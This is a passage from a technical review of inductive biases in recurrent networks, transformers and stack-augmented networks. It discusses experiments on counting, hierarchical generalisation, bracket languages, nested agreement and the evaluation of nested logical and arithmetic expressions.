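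### Counting, adding and multiplying

After one example of counting, the percentages of LSTMs that followed each rule perfectly were:

| Length of the example | No attention: count | No attention: memorise | Attention: count | Attention: memorise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 | 7 | 0 | 70 | 16 |
| 30 | 97 | 0 | 96 | 2 |
| 40 | 100 | 0 | 99 | 0 |

Convolutional networks and transformers never counted. At every length, at least 90% of them produced the memorised output whatever the input.

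Only 7% of LSTMs without attention counted perfectly at length 20, but the second measure showed a clear preference for counting, with a description length of 2.5 nats against 55.7 for memorising. At length 10, memorising had the shorter description length for both kinds of LSTM. Some of the improvement with length may come from the test, which used inputs up to ten symbols shorter or longer than the training example. An LSTM trained on ten symbols therefore had to handle inputs up to twice as long as its example, while one trained on 40 had to handle inputs at most a quarter longer.

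Weiss and colleagues had shown that LSTMs can count, and these results show that they also tend to count when the data don't require it. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* later found that traditional recurrent networks easily extend counting beyond their training range, whereas transformers' ability to do so depends on how they encode positions.

In the second task, the LSTM's preference changed with the length of the training example. Without attention, 95% of LSTMs added when trained on an example with ten a's, and 94% doubled when trained on one with twenty. With attention, 97% memorised when trained on an example with five a's, and 98% doubled when trained on one with twenty. Convolutional networks and transformers memorised every time.

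Kharitonov and Chaabouni also tried an example in which the output was three times as long as the input. For a training input of length $l$ and a test input of length $m$, the output could have length $2l + m$, $l + 2m$ or $3m$. LSTMs without attention most often followed $2l + m$ when $l$ was 5 (49% of runs), $l + 2m$ when it was 10 (92%) and $3m$ when it was 20 (78%). The architecture therefore has no fixed preference among these rules, since changing the length of a single training example can change which one it follows. They suggest that this happens because LSTMs avoid adding large constants.

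### Composition and memorisation

The "thrice" task is a small test of compositional behaviour because the correct output depends on combining the modifier with the symbol after it. It involves no nesting, so a network could succeed without sensitivity to hierarchy.

Convolutional networks were best at composition. With 36 examples of "thrice", 75% of them applied it perfectly to the four remaining symbols, but with six examples their description length was lower for memorisation. LSTMs followed neither rule perfectly in any run. With 36 examples, LSTMs with attention had a slightly lower description length for composition (62.3 nats) than for memorisation (70.9), while those without attention showed no significant difference. With six examples, both kinds favoured memorisation. Transformers favoured memorisation throughout, and even with 36 examples their description length was 6.4 nats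 for memorisation and 147.8 for composition.

When Kharitonov and Chaabouni lengthened the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual symbols, from 16 numbers to 64, the share of LSTMs that composed perfectly rose from 0% to 95%, with or without attention. They describe the networks' biases as robust because changes in the number of layers and the sizes of the hidden state and embeddings reversed a preference in only three of 136 settings. But that count leaves out changes like this one, where a weak or absent preference became strong. A null result from one set of network sizes is therefore poor evidence that LSTMs lack a compositional bias.

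They also tested networks on SCAN, a larger artificial task that involves translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions. In training, "jump" appeared only on its own, while other verbs appeared in all kinds of commands. LSTMs got almost none of the longer "jump" commands right. Yet for LSTMs without attention, the description length was 8,300 nats for the compositional answers and 45,000 for answers that always produced a single jump. The failure therefore did not come from a preference for that memorised answer. But the memorised answer was easy to rule out, since training had shown that longer commands with other verbs produce longer outputs.

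### The middle symbol of a nested string

On the nested strings, the architectures differed sharply:

| Network | Hierarchical rule, perfect runs | Linear rule, perfect runs | Description length, hierarchical | Description length, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 5% | 0% | 31.0 | 61.8 |
| LSTM, attention | 30% | 0% | 26.3 | 57.2 |
| Transformer | 69% | 0% | 4.8 | 35.0 |
| Convolutional network | 0% | 100% | 202.6 | 0.0 |

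Most LSTMs followed neither rule perfectly, but their description lengths favoured the hierarchical one. With 1,024 hidden units instead of 512, neither kind of LSTM significantly favoured either rule. Larger sizes had the opposite effect on transformers, which followed the hierarchical rule perfectly in every run when their embeddings had at least 64 dimensions.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni conclude that transformers and, to a lesser degree, LSTMs have a hierarchical bias. But a network can pass this test without representing any nesting. In every test string, the middle symbol is either the odd one out, as in aaabaaa, or the same as all the others. A network could output whichever symbol differs from the first, or the first symbol if none does. This rule always gives the "hierarchical" answer, even though it ignores the symbol's position. A test string such as abaaaba would distinguish this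 rule from the hierarchical one, because its middle symbol is a, but the symbol that differs from the first is b.

The linear rule may also have been unusually hard for an LSTM, which has to count to five, store the fifth symbol and ignore the rest. The convolutional network has a learned vector for each position, so it can identify the fifth symbol by its position vector. Its preference for the linear rule might come from this position encoding rather than from convolution.

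### Nested strings and English questions

On English questions, McCoy and colleagues' LSTMs almost always followed the linear rule. Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the difference from their own results to dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. They used a dropout rate of 50% and say that McCoy and colleagues used 10%. They also report that LSTMs shift to linear behaviour when dropout is low.

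Their measurements do not support a shift that large. With dropout switching off half of the units, the linear answers had about twice the description length of the hierarchical ones in LSTMs both with and without attention. Without dropout, the description length of the linear answers was 8% greater in LSTMs without attention and 8% smaller in those with it, and neither difference was significant. No LSTM followed the linear rule perfectly at any dropout rate. Less dropout removed the hierarchical preference without creating a linear one, so it cannot by itself explain the near-zero scores on questions. Training McCoy and colleagues' LSTMs on questions with more dropout would test its effect directly.

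The two tasks also differ in what their rules require. In questions, a network can follow the linear rule without counting, by storing the first auxiliary and ignoring any later one. The hierarchical rule requires the main clause's auxiliary, which is less deeply nested than the relative clause's. In the strings, the hierarchical answer is the most deeply nested symbol. A tendency to pick the innermost element would therefore help a network find the hierarchical answer in the strings but hinder it in questions. The LSTM could be learning whichever rule is easier to compute in each task, without a general preference for hierarchy or word order.

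Transformers are stronger evidence against a general bias, because they had the strongest hierarchical preference on the strings but the strongest linear preference in Petty and Frank's experiments on questions. This agrees with McCoy and colleagues' view that evidence for a hierarchical bias must come from several tasks.

Biases found on artificial tasks can also matter for natural language. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, modified a transformer's attention and raised its accuracy on SCAN's withheld "jump" commands from 3.4% to 43.0%. The change did not improve translation from German into English, for which there was plenty of data, but it did improve translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala, for which there was little. The modified transformer was also better at combining French nouns and adjectives in an order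 that training had withheld for those nouns. These results concern transformers and composition rather than recurrence, but they suggest that a learner's bias matters more when the data leave more undecided.

### Sharing weights across time steps

Kharitonov and Chaabouni see their results as support for the view in *Rethinking Innateness* that biases can emerge from low-level wiring. Their LSTMs certainly extended single examples in ways that nobody had built in, but the experiments do not identify the responsible part of the design. One candidate is the reuse of the same weights at every step. Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, isolated its effect by comparing a recurrent network with a feedforward network that has one layer for every time step. Both compute

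$$h^t = W^{(t-1)} \phi(h^{t-1}) + U x^{t-1}$$

where φ is a function applied to each entry. The recurrent network uses one matrix $W$ throughout, and the feedforward network has a separate matrix for each step.

This affects how similar the hidden states at different steps become. If training makes two states similar, applying the same matrix to both tends to make the next two similar as well. Separate matrices, whose starting values are unrelated, send them in unrelated directions. Bauer and colleagues measure this similarity for a network with $N$ hidden units as

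$$H^{tt'} = \frac{1}{N} h^t \cdot h^{t'}$$

In the linear case, a network's output at a step without a training label depends on how similar its state is to the states at labelled steps. With one labelled step $s$, their formula for the output $f^t$ reduces to

$$f^t = \frac{H^{ts}}{H^{ss} + \kappa} \, y^s$$

where $y^s$ is the label and κ is the amount of noise in training. Let $H^{ss}$ and $y^s$ be 1 and κ be 0.1. If the similarity between the two steps is 0.8, the output at the unlabelled step is 0.73. If it is 0, the output is 0. In the theory, states at unlabelled steps of the feedforward network remain uncorrelated with the others, so its output there falls back to zero. In the recurrent network, the influence of a label can spread through similarities between steps.

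Bauer and colleagues trained a recurrent network and a feedforward network to produce a sine wave, with labels at only some of the time steps. The recurrent network filled in the rest of the wave from a few labels, while the feedforward network needed many more. The feedforward network can represent everything the recurrent one can, since its weight matrices could all be equal, so the difference comes from inductive bias. Sharing weights mattered much less when the only input came at the first step and the only label at the last. With a strong enough learning signal, the recurrent network's states became similar across time, but the two networks still made similar predictions.

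This mechanism fits the LSTM's tendency to count, because adding one for every *a* is the same operation at every step. But the derivation mostly covers linear networks without gates, and filling in gaps in a wave is easier than continuing a pattern beyond its end. Weight sharing alone also cannot explain why LSTMs counted and transformers memorised, since a transformer uses the same weights at every position too, though not to update a running state. The theory gives no reason to expect a preference for hierarchy, because a recurrent network can implement the linear rule for questions by applying the same operation at every step to store the first auxiliary in a sentence.

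## Deeply nested sentences and networks with a built-in stack

A network that follows the linear rule for questions has to remember only one auxiliary, but nested clauses require it to remember a list. In "The keys that the man that the dogs chase holds are red", three subjects come before the first verb, and the network has to recall whether each was singular or plural in reverse order: plural for "chase", singular for "holds" and plural for "are". If a recurrent network gets such sentences wrong, its design may be unable to store the list, or training may not have found a way to store it. Proofs about strings of brackets show that recurrent networks can store such lists.

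### Brackets nested to a fixed depth

A Dyck language consists of all correctly nested strings of brackets of $k$ kinds. With two kinds, ([]()) belongs to the language and ([)] does not. An opening bracket resembles the subject of a sentence, because something later has to match it and everything in between must be complete first.

Brackets can nest to any depth, so no network with a fixed number of finite-precision units can handle the whole language. English demands less, since people rarely centre-embed clauses more than three deep. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, therefore defined Dyck-$(k,m)$, which contains only the strings that never have more than $m$ brackets open at once:

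$$\text{openings}(w_{1:t}) - \text{closings}(w_{1:t}) \le m \quad \text{for every } t$$

Here $w_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ symbols of the string. To generate this language, a network must always give each permitted next symbol at least some fixed probability and each forbidden symbol less than that. Hewitt and colleagues proved that SRNs and LSTMs can do this with a number of units proportional to $m \log k$.

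Their LSTM divides its cell state into $m$ slots, one for each level of depth. At an opening bracket, the input gate opens only at the first empty slot, and the forget gate keeps everything else. At a closing bracket, the forget gate erases the last filled slot. The output gate lets only the last filled slot into the hidden state, so the prediction depends on the bracket that has to close next. With three slots, the string ([()] runs as follows:

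| Symbol read | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Visible in the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | | | ( |
| [ | ( | [ | | [ |
| ( | ( | [ | ( | ( |
| ) | ( | [ | | [ |
| ] | ( | | | ( |

An SRN has no gates and applies the same matrix at every step, so it cannot shift the list one way for an opening bracket and the other way for a closing one. The SRN in the proof computes both shifted lists, in separate halves of its hidden state. The current symbol then adds a large negative number to the half that doesn't apply, and the squashing function turns that half into zeros. The SRN therefore needs twice as many units as the LSTM does.

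Writing each bracket in a binary code keeps the slots small, and the LSTM needs $3m\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - m$ units in all. With 100,000 kinds of bracket, about the size of a large vocabulary, and a depth of 3, that is 150 units. A network with a separate unit for each possible list would need $10^{20}$. No design can do much better than the LSTM, because there are $k^m$ possible lists of $m$ open brackets, and $d$ units with $p$ bits each can take only $2^{dp}$ different values. The number of units must therefore satisfy

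$$d \ge \frac{m \log_2 k}{p}$$

For two kinds of bracket and a depth of 3, the LSTM construction needs six units, two more than the networks of Suzgun and colleagues had.

### Storage and preference

*On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (Svete, Chan and Cotterell, 2024) showed that the memory slots in the proof's construction can hold any short list. A model that predicts each word from the previous three, for example, could use them to store those three words, discarding the oldest as each new word arrives. That list has no nesting, yet a recurrent network can store it just as compactly as a list of open brackets. The proof therefore shows that recurrent networks can represent hierarchy, but it gives no reason to expect that they are biased toward it, so it does not explain why they do well at syntax.

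The slot method depends on gates that can see the previous hidden state, since that is how the LSTM finds its last filled slot. Newer recurrent designs such as Mamba gave this up in order to train in parallel. In a state-space layer, the update is

$$h_t = A(x_t) \circ h_{t-1} + B(x_t)$$

and the gate $A$ depends only on the layer's current input. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, proved that such models can still handle brackets of bounded depth with optimal memory, and without simulating a stack. It is enough to count the current depth in one layer and, in the next, to keep the last bracket that opened at each depth. A closing bracket then doesn't have to erase anything, because the count already indicates which stored bracket matters.

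Sarrof and colleagues report that experiments with Mamba agree with their theory. The weakness they found is unrelated to nesting. Mamba's gates are never negative, so unlike an SRN, it cannot tell whether an arbitrarily long string contains an even number of ones.

### What LSTMs learn from bracket strings

Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of exactly the size their formula gives, on languages with 2 to 128 kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of 3 or 5. After 20 million symbols, the networks' average error in predicting the right closing bracket was below 0.0001, even though some test strings were up to twice as long as the training strings. For the larger languages, the training data contained only a small fraction of the possible lists of open brackets, so the networks cannot have memorised each list separately.

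Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) had reported less encouraging results in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*. They had LSTMs read the beginning of a string with two kinds of bracket and predict which kind would close next. With 50 units, the error rate was only 0.38%. But when they trained 10-unit networks only on odd nesting depths, the average error was 5.9 times higher on the withheld even depths. Networks trained only on shallower examples did much worse still on deeper ones.

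These LSTMs had nonetheless learned which brackets mattered. Sennhauser and Berwick trained a second network to recover earlier symbols from the hidden and cell states of an LSTM with 20 units. The second network identified the kind of the fourth-to-last bracket with less than 1.8% error if it was still open, but with 33% error if it had been closed. A system that follows the rule would also forget closed brackets. Sennhauser and Berwick concluded from the poor generalisation that the LSTM had learned a statistical approximation to the rule.

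Hewitt and colleagues tested strings longer than those in training, but never deeper ones, because their language had a maximum depth. Sennhauser and Berwick withheld some depths from training, although their LSTMs also did badly on withheld distances between brackets. The rule may also have been harder for their networks to learn because they received one answer per example, while a language model receives one at every symbol.

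### Longer sentences and deeper sentences

Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, built a language in which they could vary length and depth separately. It has five nouns, five verbs and five filler words, and its grammar has one setting for each property:

```
Sentence    →  Subject Verb-phrase             probability 1 − p1
            or Subject Sentence Verb-phrase    probability p1
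Subject     →  noun                            probability 1 − p2
            or filler Subject                  probability p2
Verb-phrase →  verb                            probability 1 − p2
            or filler Verb-phrase              probability p2
```

Each verb agrees in number with its own subject, and the fillers have no number. Raising $p_1$ nests more sentences inside one another. Raising $p_2$ adds fillers, which increases the distance between subject and verb without changing the depth. With $p_1 = 0.5$, half of all sentences have a single subject and about 3% have five nested ones, the most the training data allowed.

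Lakretz and colleagues set each of the two probabilities to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, which gave nine training sets of a million words each. They trained six designs to predict the next word: the SRN, the GRU, the LSTM, the ordered-neurons LSTM, and versions of the SRN and LSTM with an added stack. They tested the networks on sentences with one to ten nested subjects and a fixed number of fillers, up to 32, between neighbouring nouns and verbs, and scored each verb as in the English agreement tests.

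All six designs handled longer distances than those in their training data. The LSTM trained with both settings at 0.5 handled 32 fillers in a row when there was only one subject, though its training data never had more than 16. None generalised reliably to more deeply nested sentences. The LSTMs also did fairly poorly on some combinations of depth and distance within the range of their training data.

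In sentences with more than five subjects, the same LSTM did well on the innermost verbs, which come first, and on the outermost verb, which comes last, but badly on the verbs between them. In the sentence about the keys, "holds" is in that middle position. The number units described earlier could produce this pattern, since the short-range units favour the latest subject, the long-range units favour the first, and neither favours the subjects in between.

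Lakretz and colleagues then removed single units from this LSTM. In sentences with three subjects, removing unit 23 reduced accuracy on the middle and outermost verbs to about chance when their subjects were singular. The unit's activity encoded the grammatical number of all three subjects at once. After the third noun, that noun's number had a large effect on the unit's value, and the numbers of the earlier nouns had smaller effects, like the later digits of a decimal.

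This solution is very different from the one in the proof, where each level of depth has its own slot. It also suggests why depth is harder than length. Each additional subject requires another, finer distinction within the same range of values, while a filler only requires the unit to maintain the distinctions it already has. Length still matters when those distinctions are fine. With two subjects and 12 fillers between neighbouring nouns and verbs, the unit no longer separated singular from plural outer subjects by the outer verb.

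Lakretz and colleagues concluded that none of the networks had learned the recursive rule. Expecting the networks to handle sentences deeper than those in training is a high standard, because the training data fit both a rule with no limit on depth and one that stops at five levels. The LSTM in the proof has a fixed number of slots, so it would fail the same test. People also have trouble with deeply nested sentences. They tend to accept a sentence with two nested relative clauses and a missing verb, but only when the missing verb is the middle one. The networks' errors at depths they had seen in training are better evidence that they hadn't learned the rule, although the networks had at most 32 units per layer.

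### Nested subjects in ordinary English

Transformers have trouble with nesting as well. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 and the English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues on two kinds of sentence:

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Short inner dependency | The keys that the man **holds** are … |
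| Long inner dependency | The keys that the man near the cabinets **holds** are … |

On the short version, the largest GPT-2 was almost always right about both verbs, while the LSTM made more errors on the outer verb than on the inner one. But when "near the cabinets" was added, all four transformers did worse than chance on the inner verb, choosing the plural "hold" more than half the time. The LSTM also fell below chance on the inner verb, both here and in the reverse case, where a plural noun comes between two singular ones. All the models remained above chance on the outer verb, even though it is further from its subject.

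The LSTM's mechanism explains its error fairly well. The long-range units already hold the number of "keys", and the short-range units switch to "cabinets", so no unit is left to carry the number of "man". Nobody had found a comparable circuit in the transformers. Italian speakers in an earlier experiment also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they stayed above chance.

The larger transformer in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* shows that later models can do well on nested agreement without recurrence or a stack, since a standard transformer has neither. However, the model differs from GPT-2 in many ways besides being newer.

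### How a differentiable stack works

A stack is the obvious memory for nested sentences. A network could push each subject's grammatical number onto the stack, leave the stack unchanged at fillers, and pop one number at each verb. This procedure works at any depth. Such a network is hard to train, however, because gradient descent needs small changes in the weights to cause small changes in the output, and an ordinary stack can only push or not push.

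Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, used a stack that performs all its operations at once, each to some degree. At every step, the network produces three weights that add up to 1, for push, pop and no-op (leaving the stack as it is). The new value at the top is

$$s_t[0] = a_{\text{push}} \, v_t + a_{\text{pop}} \, s_{t-1}[1] + a_{\text{no-op}} \, s_{t-1}[0]$$

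where $v_t$ is the value to push, $s_{t-1}[0]$ is the old top and $s_{t-1}[1]$ is the value below it. The other positions change in the same way. Suppose the stack holds 0.9 above 0.2, and everything below that counts as 0. The network wants to push 0.5, with weights of 0.7 for push, 0.1 for pop and 0.2 for no-op:

| Position | After a full push | After a full pop | After a no-op | Blended result |
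|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.35 + 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.55 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.63 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.67 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 + 0 + 0 = 0.14 |

The network receives the top of the stack as an extra input at the next step. If a slightly larger push weight would have improved the prediction, gradient descent adjusts the network to produce a larger one, so training needs no labels for when to push or pop. When the weights are exactly 0 and 1, the structure is an ordinary stack.

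Blending also lets small errors accumulate. On one counting task, Joulin and Mikolov's network was right for 43.3% of the lengths they tested, and for 100% once they rounded its operations at test time. Its advantage was clearer when it had to store a sequence and repeat it in reverse. Networks with stacks could learn this, but SRNs and LSTMs did not seem to generalise. Gradient descent alone often failed on the harder tasks, so Joulin and Mikolov trained repeatedly from different starting weights.

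Lakretz and colleagues used stacks of this kind in two of their six designs. The LSTM with a stack did best, with perfect scores at almost all depths and distances within the training range. It also handled longer distances in sentences with up to three subjects. But it did not generalise to deeper sentences, and it was also weakest on the middle verbs. Other researchers had found that networks with stacks could learn to match two kinds of bracket almost perfectly. The stack could have held any number of subjects, so the failure came from what the network learned in training. The LSTM that controls the stack has its own memory, and nothing forces it to use the stack when it never needs more than five levels.

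### Keeping several parses at once

The blended stack stores an average at each position, but loses track of which values belong together. This matters when a sentence has more than one possible structure. DuSell and Chiang (2020), in *Learning Context-Free Languages with Nondeterministic Stack RNNs*, illustrate the problem with strings that consist of a first half followed by its mirror image, such as 0110. A machine reading from left to right should push symbols during the first half and pop them during the second, but nothing marks the middle. If a symbol matches the top of the stack, the machine might have reached the second half, or it might not:

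| Symbol read | Stack if still in the first half | Stack if in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0 1 | – |
| 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 1 1 0 | empty |

The right-hand end of each stack is the top. An empty stack means that the string so far could be complete. A nondeterministic stack keeps both possibilities and gives each a weight. If the network weights pushing at 0.4 and popping at 0.6 at the third symbol, it reads 0.4 for a 1 on top and 0.6 for a 0. Later symbols can still favour either history because the stack stores them separately.

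The number of possible stacks can grow exponentially with the length of the string. DuSell and Chiang avoid listing them all by using Bernard Lang's 1974 algorithm, which stores contents shared by several stacks only once. For a string of length $n$, the algorithm's memory use grows with $n^2$ and its running time with $n^3$. This is practical for single sentences but slow compared with an ordinary LSTM.

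DuSell and Chiang expected the method to make training easier even when one stack would be enough, because a network with a blended stack can learn only from the one stack it has built, whereas a network with a nondeterministic stack learns from all possible sequences of operations. The results mostly supported this. *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023) reports that the new network predicted mirror-image strings with a marked middle much better than an LSTM and two earlier stack networks did, after far fewer updates. It also did better on two of three languages that require tracking several possibilities at once.

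### Stacks and the choice between two rules

These experiments tested whether a stack helps a network learn nesting from data that contain it. DuSell and Cotterell tested whether a stack makes a network prefer the hierarchical rule when the data are ambiguous. They added either the blended stack or the nondeterministic one to SRNs, LSTMs and transformers. In the transformers, the stack replaced the attention mechanism in one or two of the five layers. Each network had about 200,000 parameters and was trained as a language model on each input sentence followed by its output. For each architecture, DuSell and Cotterell searched for good training settings, then trained five networks.

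They used McCoy and colleagues' question-formation task, but with a stricter measure as well as the usual first-word score. It is the average probability that the network produces the whole question exactly as a rule requires. The transformers' results, in per cent, were:

| Transformer | Whole question, hierarchical | Whole question, linear | First word, hierarchical | First word, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
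| No stack | 0.5 | 11.2 | 64.5 | 35.5 |
| One blended stack | 3.9 | 20.2 | 32.5 | 67.5 |
| One nondeterministic stack | 31.8 | 1.8 | 73.2 | 26.8 |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 19.1 | 6.7 | 86.2 | 13.5 |

All of these networks got at least 99% of the ordinary test sentences right. The transformer with one nondeterministic stack also produced 32% of the withheld questions correctly, which is remarkable because networks in earlier work that had no correct trees typically produced none correctly.

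However, the effect is not very stable. The standard deviation over the five runs was 19 percentage points, and on a variant of the task that adds the auxiliary "have", the same design formed 14.0% of questions by the hierarchical rule and 12.9% by the linear rule. The improvement also depended on the type of stack, since one blended stack made the first-word preference more linear.

On tense reinflection, the transformers still followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. DuSell and Cotterell mainly used a version with "do" and "does", in which the transformer with one nondeterministic stack followed the hierarchical rule 41.6% of the time and the linear rule 52.1%. Without a stack, it followed them 14.5% and 85.2% of the time, so the stack did weaken the linear preference. The stack did not help on McCoy and colleagues' original version, which uses forms such as "swims".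 There, 5.6% of the answers were hierarchical with the stack and 7.9% without it. Like the GRU with location-based attention, these transformers preferred the hierarchical rule on questions but not on tense.

### Stacks in the recurrent networks

The same experiments provide much less evidence about recurrent networks, because most of these never learned the tasks. The average probabilities of producing an ordinary test sentence correctly, in per cent, were:

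| Network | English questions | German questions | Tense, with "do" | Active to passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | 46.5 | 32.4 | 50.8 | 92.6 |
| SRN, blended stack | 2.2 | 27.4 | 12.9 | 84.8 |
| SRN, nondeterministic stack | 2.7 | 18.9 | 18.2 | 74.7 |
| LSTM | 0.3 | 23.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| LSTM, blended stack | 0.2 | 20.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| LSTM, nondeterministic stack | 0.2 | 19.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

In these networks, the stack's reading arrives one step late, after the network has made its prediction. DuSell and Cotterell tried also sending the reading directly to the output. This raised the score of the LSTM with a nondeterministic stack to 64.8% on German questions, but only to 11.8% on English ones.

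DuSell and Cotterell blame these failures on the lack of attention. A stack does little to make up for it, because a stack returns the last word first, while a question repeats most of the words in their original order. But the lack of attention cannot be the whole explanation, since McCoy and colleagues' ordered-neurons LSTMs learned the English question task without it. The networks' small size may have contributed. With 200,000 parameters spread over three layers, an LSTM has only about 90 units per layer and an SRN about 180, which might also be why the SRNs copied better. The stack's weights also counted toward the 200,000.

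If a network cannot form ordinary questions, the first word it chooses in unusual ones is weak evidence about whether it has learned hierarchical structure. The SRN without a stack put the main auxiliary first 65.9% of the time, but the standard deviation between runs was 20 percentage points. The SRN with a nondeterministic stack chose the main auxiliary 52.5% of the time and the first auxiliary 43.3% of the time.

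The preference was much clearer on German questions, where the LSTM without a stack chose the main auxiliary 99.2% of the time and the SRN 84.5%. But German word order may make this choice easy. In "dein Rabe, der gegessen hat, kann feiern" ("your raven who has eaten can celebrate"), a comma follows the relative clause's auxiliary "hat" but not the main auxiliary "kann". A network could use that local clue without tracking phrases. Transformers without stacks also strongly preferred the main auxiliary in German.

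The other two tasks are slight evidence against the stack. On tense, the SRN chose the main verb's form by the linear rule 91.8% of the time without a stack and 93.4% with a nondeterministic one. The other task, turning active sentences into passive ones, is the only one of the four that a recurrent network learned well. Its hierarchical rule moves the object to the front, and its linear rule moves the second noun. On the withheld sentences, the SRN rarely followed either rule, moving the object in 6.1% of cases and the second noun in 14.6%. With a nondeterministic stack, it moved the object in 4.7% of cases.

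In DuSell and Cotterell's experiments, therefore, only transformers succeeded with questions, and the results do not show whether a stack can give a recurrent network the same preference. A fairer test would add the stack to a recurrent encoder and decoder with attention, which can already copy the sentences.

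## Computing the meaning of nested expressions

Agreement requires only the subject's number, but a network must combine all the parts of a phrase in the right order to work out its meaning. Researchers test this ability with small artificial languages, such as logic and arithmetic, in which each expression has one correct value.

### Logical formulas

Bowman, Manning and Potts (2015), in *Tree-structured composition in neural networks without tree-structured architectures*, asked whether an LSTM can learn from data the structure that is built into a tree-structured network. Their task, on which Tran and colleagues later compared LSTMs with transformers, was to name the logical relation between two formulas. For instance, "p3" entails "p3 or p2". The formulas "(not p2) and p6" and "not (p2 and p6)" differ only in their brackets, which determine what "not" applies to. The LSTM read the brackets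 as words in its input, while the tree networks used them to decide which parts of the formula to combine first, so both had the same information about structure.

Bowman and colleagues capped the training formulas at three, four or six operators and tested on formulas with up to twelve. Accuracy should drop abruptly just past the cap if a network depends on the shapes it has seen, and decline gradually if it has learned a general method. With a cap of four, the LSTM's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points between four and five operators, compared with 4.4 points for the next worst network. With a cap of six, the LSTM's accuracy fell by only 3 points, and it handled longer formulas better than the best tree network had with a cap of three. More complex training data can therefore make up for much of what the architecture lacks. But the three tree networks were still more accurate overall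 with a cap of six, at 97.7% to 99.6% compared with the LSTM's 94.4%, and the learning curves suggested that more examples of the same kind would not close the gap.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Ordered Memory*, repeated the test with a cap of six operators and give the accuracies for longer formulas, in per cent:

| Operators in the test formula | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
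| LSTM | 88 | 84 | 80 | 78 | 71 | 69 |
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 91 | 87 | 85 | 81 | 78 | 75 |
| Ordered Memory | 98 | 97 | 96 | 94 | 93 | 92 |
| Tree LSTM, correct trees | 94 | 92 | 92 | 88 | 87 | 86 |
| Simple tree network, correct trees | 98 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 96 |

Always choosing the most common relation would score just over 50%. The LSTM scores well above that even on expressions with twelve operators, but the simple tree network's lead over it grows from 10 points to 27.

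The LSTM did much worse when the test formulas contained a new combination of operators. Shen and colleagues trained the models without any formulas in which a negated part follows "and" or "or", then tested them on those formulas. The LSTM scored 59% and the simple tree network scored 86%.

Ordered Memory is a recurrent network with a stack of phrases. At each new symbol, it computes how many of the phrases on the stack to combine, and it uses the same learned function for every combination. It had to infer the trees, yet it did about as well as the networks that received them. Its accuracy depended on the combining function as well as the stack. When Shen and colleagues replaced that function with the one from the simple tree network, accuracy fell to between 53% and 69%. The replacement works well when the tree is given, so the difficulty seems to be learning to find the tree and combine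 its parts at the same time.

Recurrent networks can match tree networks when the language has little nesting. *Siamese recurrent networks learn first-order logic reasoning and exhibit zero-shot compositional generalization* (Mul and Zuidema, 2019) uses sentences such as "all Europeans like some Italians", which vary only in their words and in where "not" appears. GRUs scored 96.0% and LSTMs 94.6%, while the two kinds of tree network scored 94.1% and 81.7%. The recurrent networks' performance on new sentence lengths depended heavily on the lengths used in training. After training on sentences of five, seven and eight words, GRUs scored 90.4%, LSTMs 88.8% and simple recurrent networks (SRNs) 28.8% on sentences of six and nine words. After training on five to seven words, all three did poorly on eight and nine. The gap at six words apparently helped the GRUs and LSTMs learn that length can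 vary.

### Two ways to work out a sum

These scores do not show how a recurrent network computes its answers. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, studied this using nested additions and subtractions. They trained 20 GRUs and 20 SRNs, each with 15 hidden units, on expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers. Most of the GRUs also handled expressions of lengths not seen in training, up to nine numbers, with errors that grew slowly with length. Three of the SRNs learned nothing about structure, and it was unclear how much the others had learned.

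A network that reads from left to right could evaluate such an expression in two ways. The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately. At an opening bracket, it puts the current result and the pending operator on a stack, and at the closing bracket it combines them with the bracket's value. The cumulative strategy keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. A minus sign before a bracket reverses the signs inside, so this strategy has to remember a sign for every open bracket, but it never stores earlier results. On (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the two strategies run as follows:

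| Symbols read | Recursive: value of the current bracket | Recursive: on the stack | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( 5 | 5 | | 5 |
| − ( ( 2 | 2 | 5 − | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| − 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 5 − | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| ) + 7 | −1 + 7 = 6 | 5 − | 6 − 7 = −1 |
| ) ) | 5 − 6 = −1 | | −1 |

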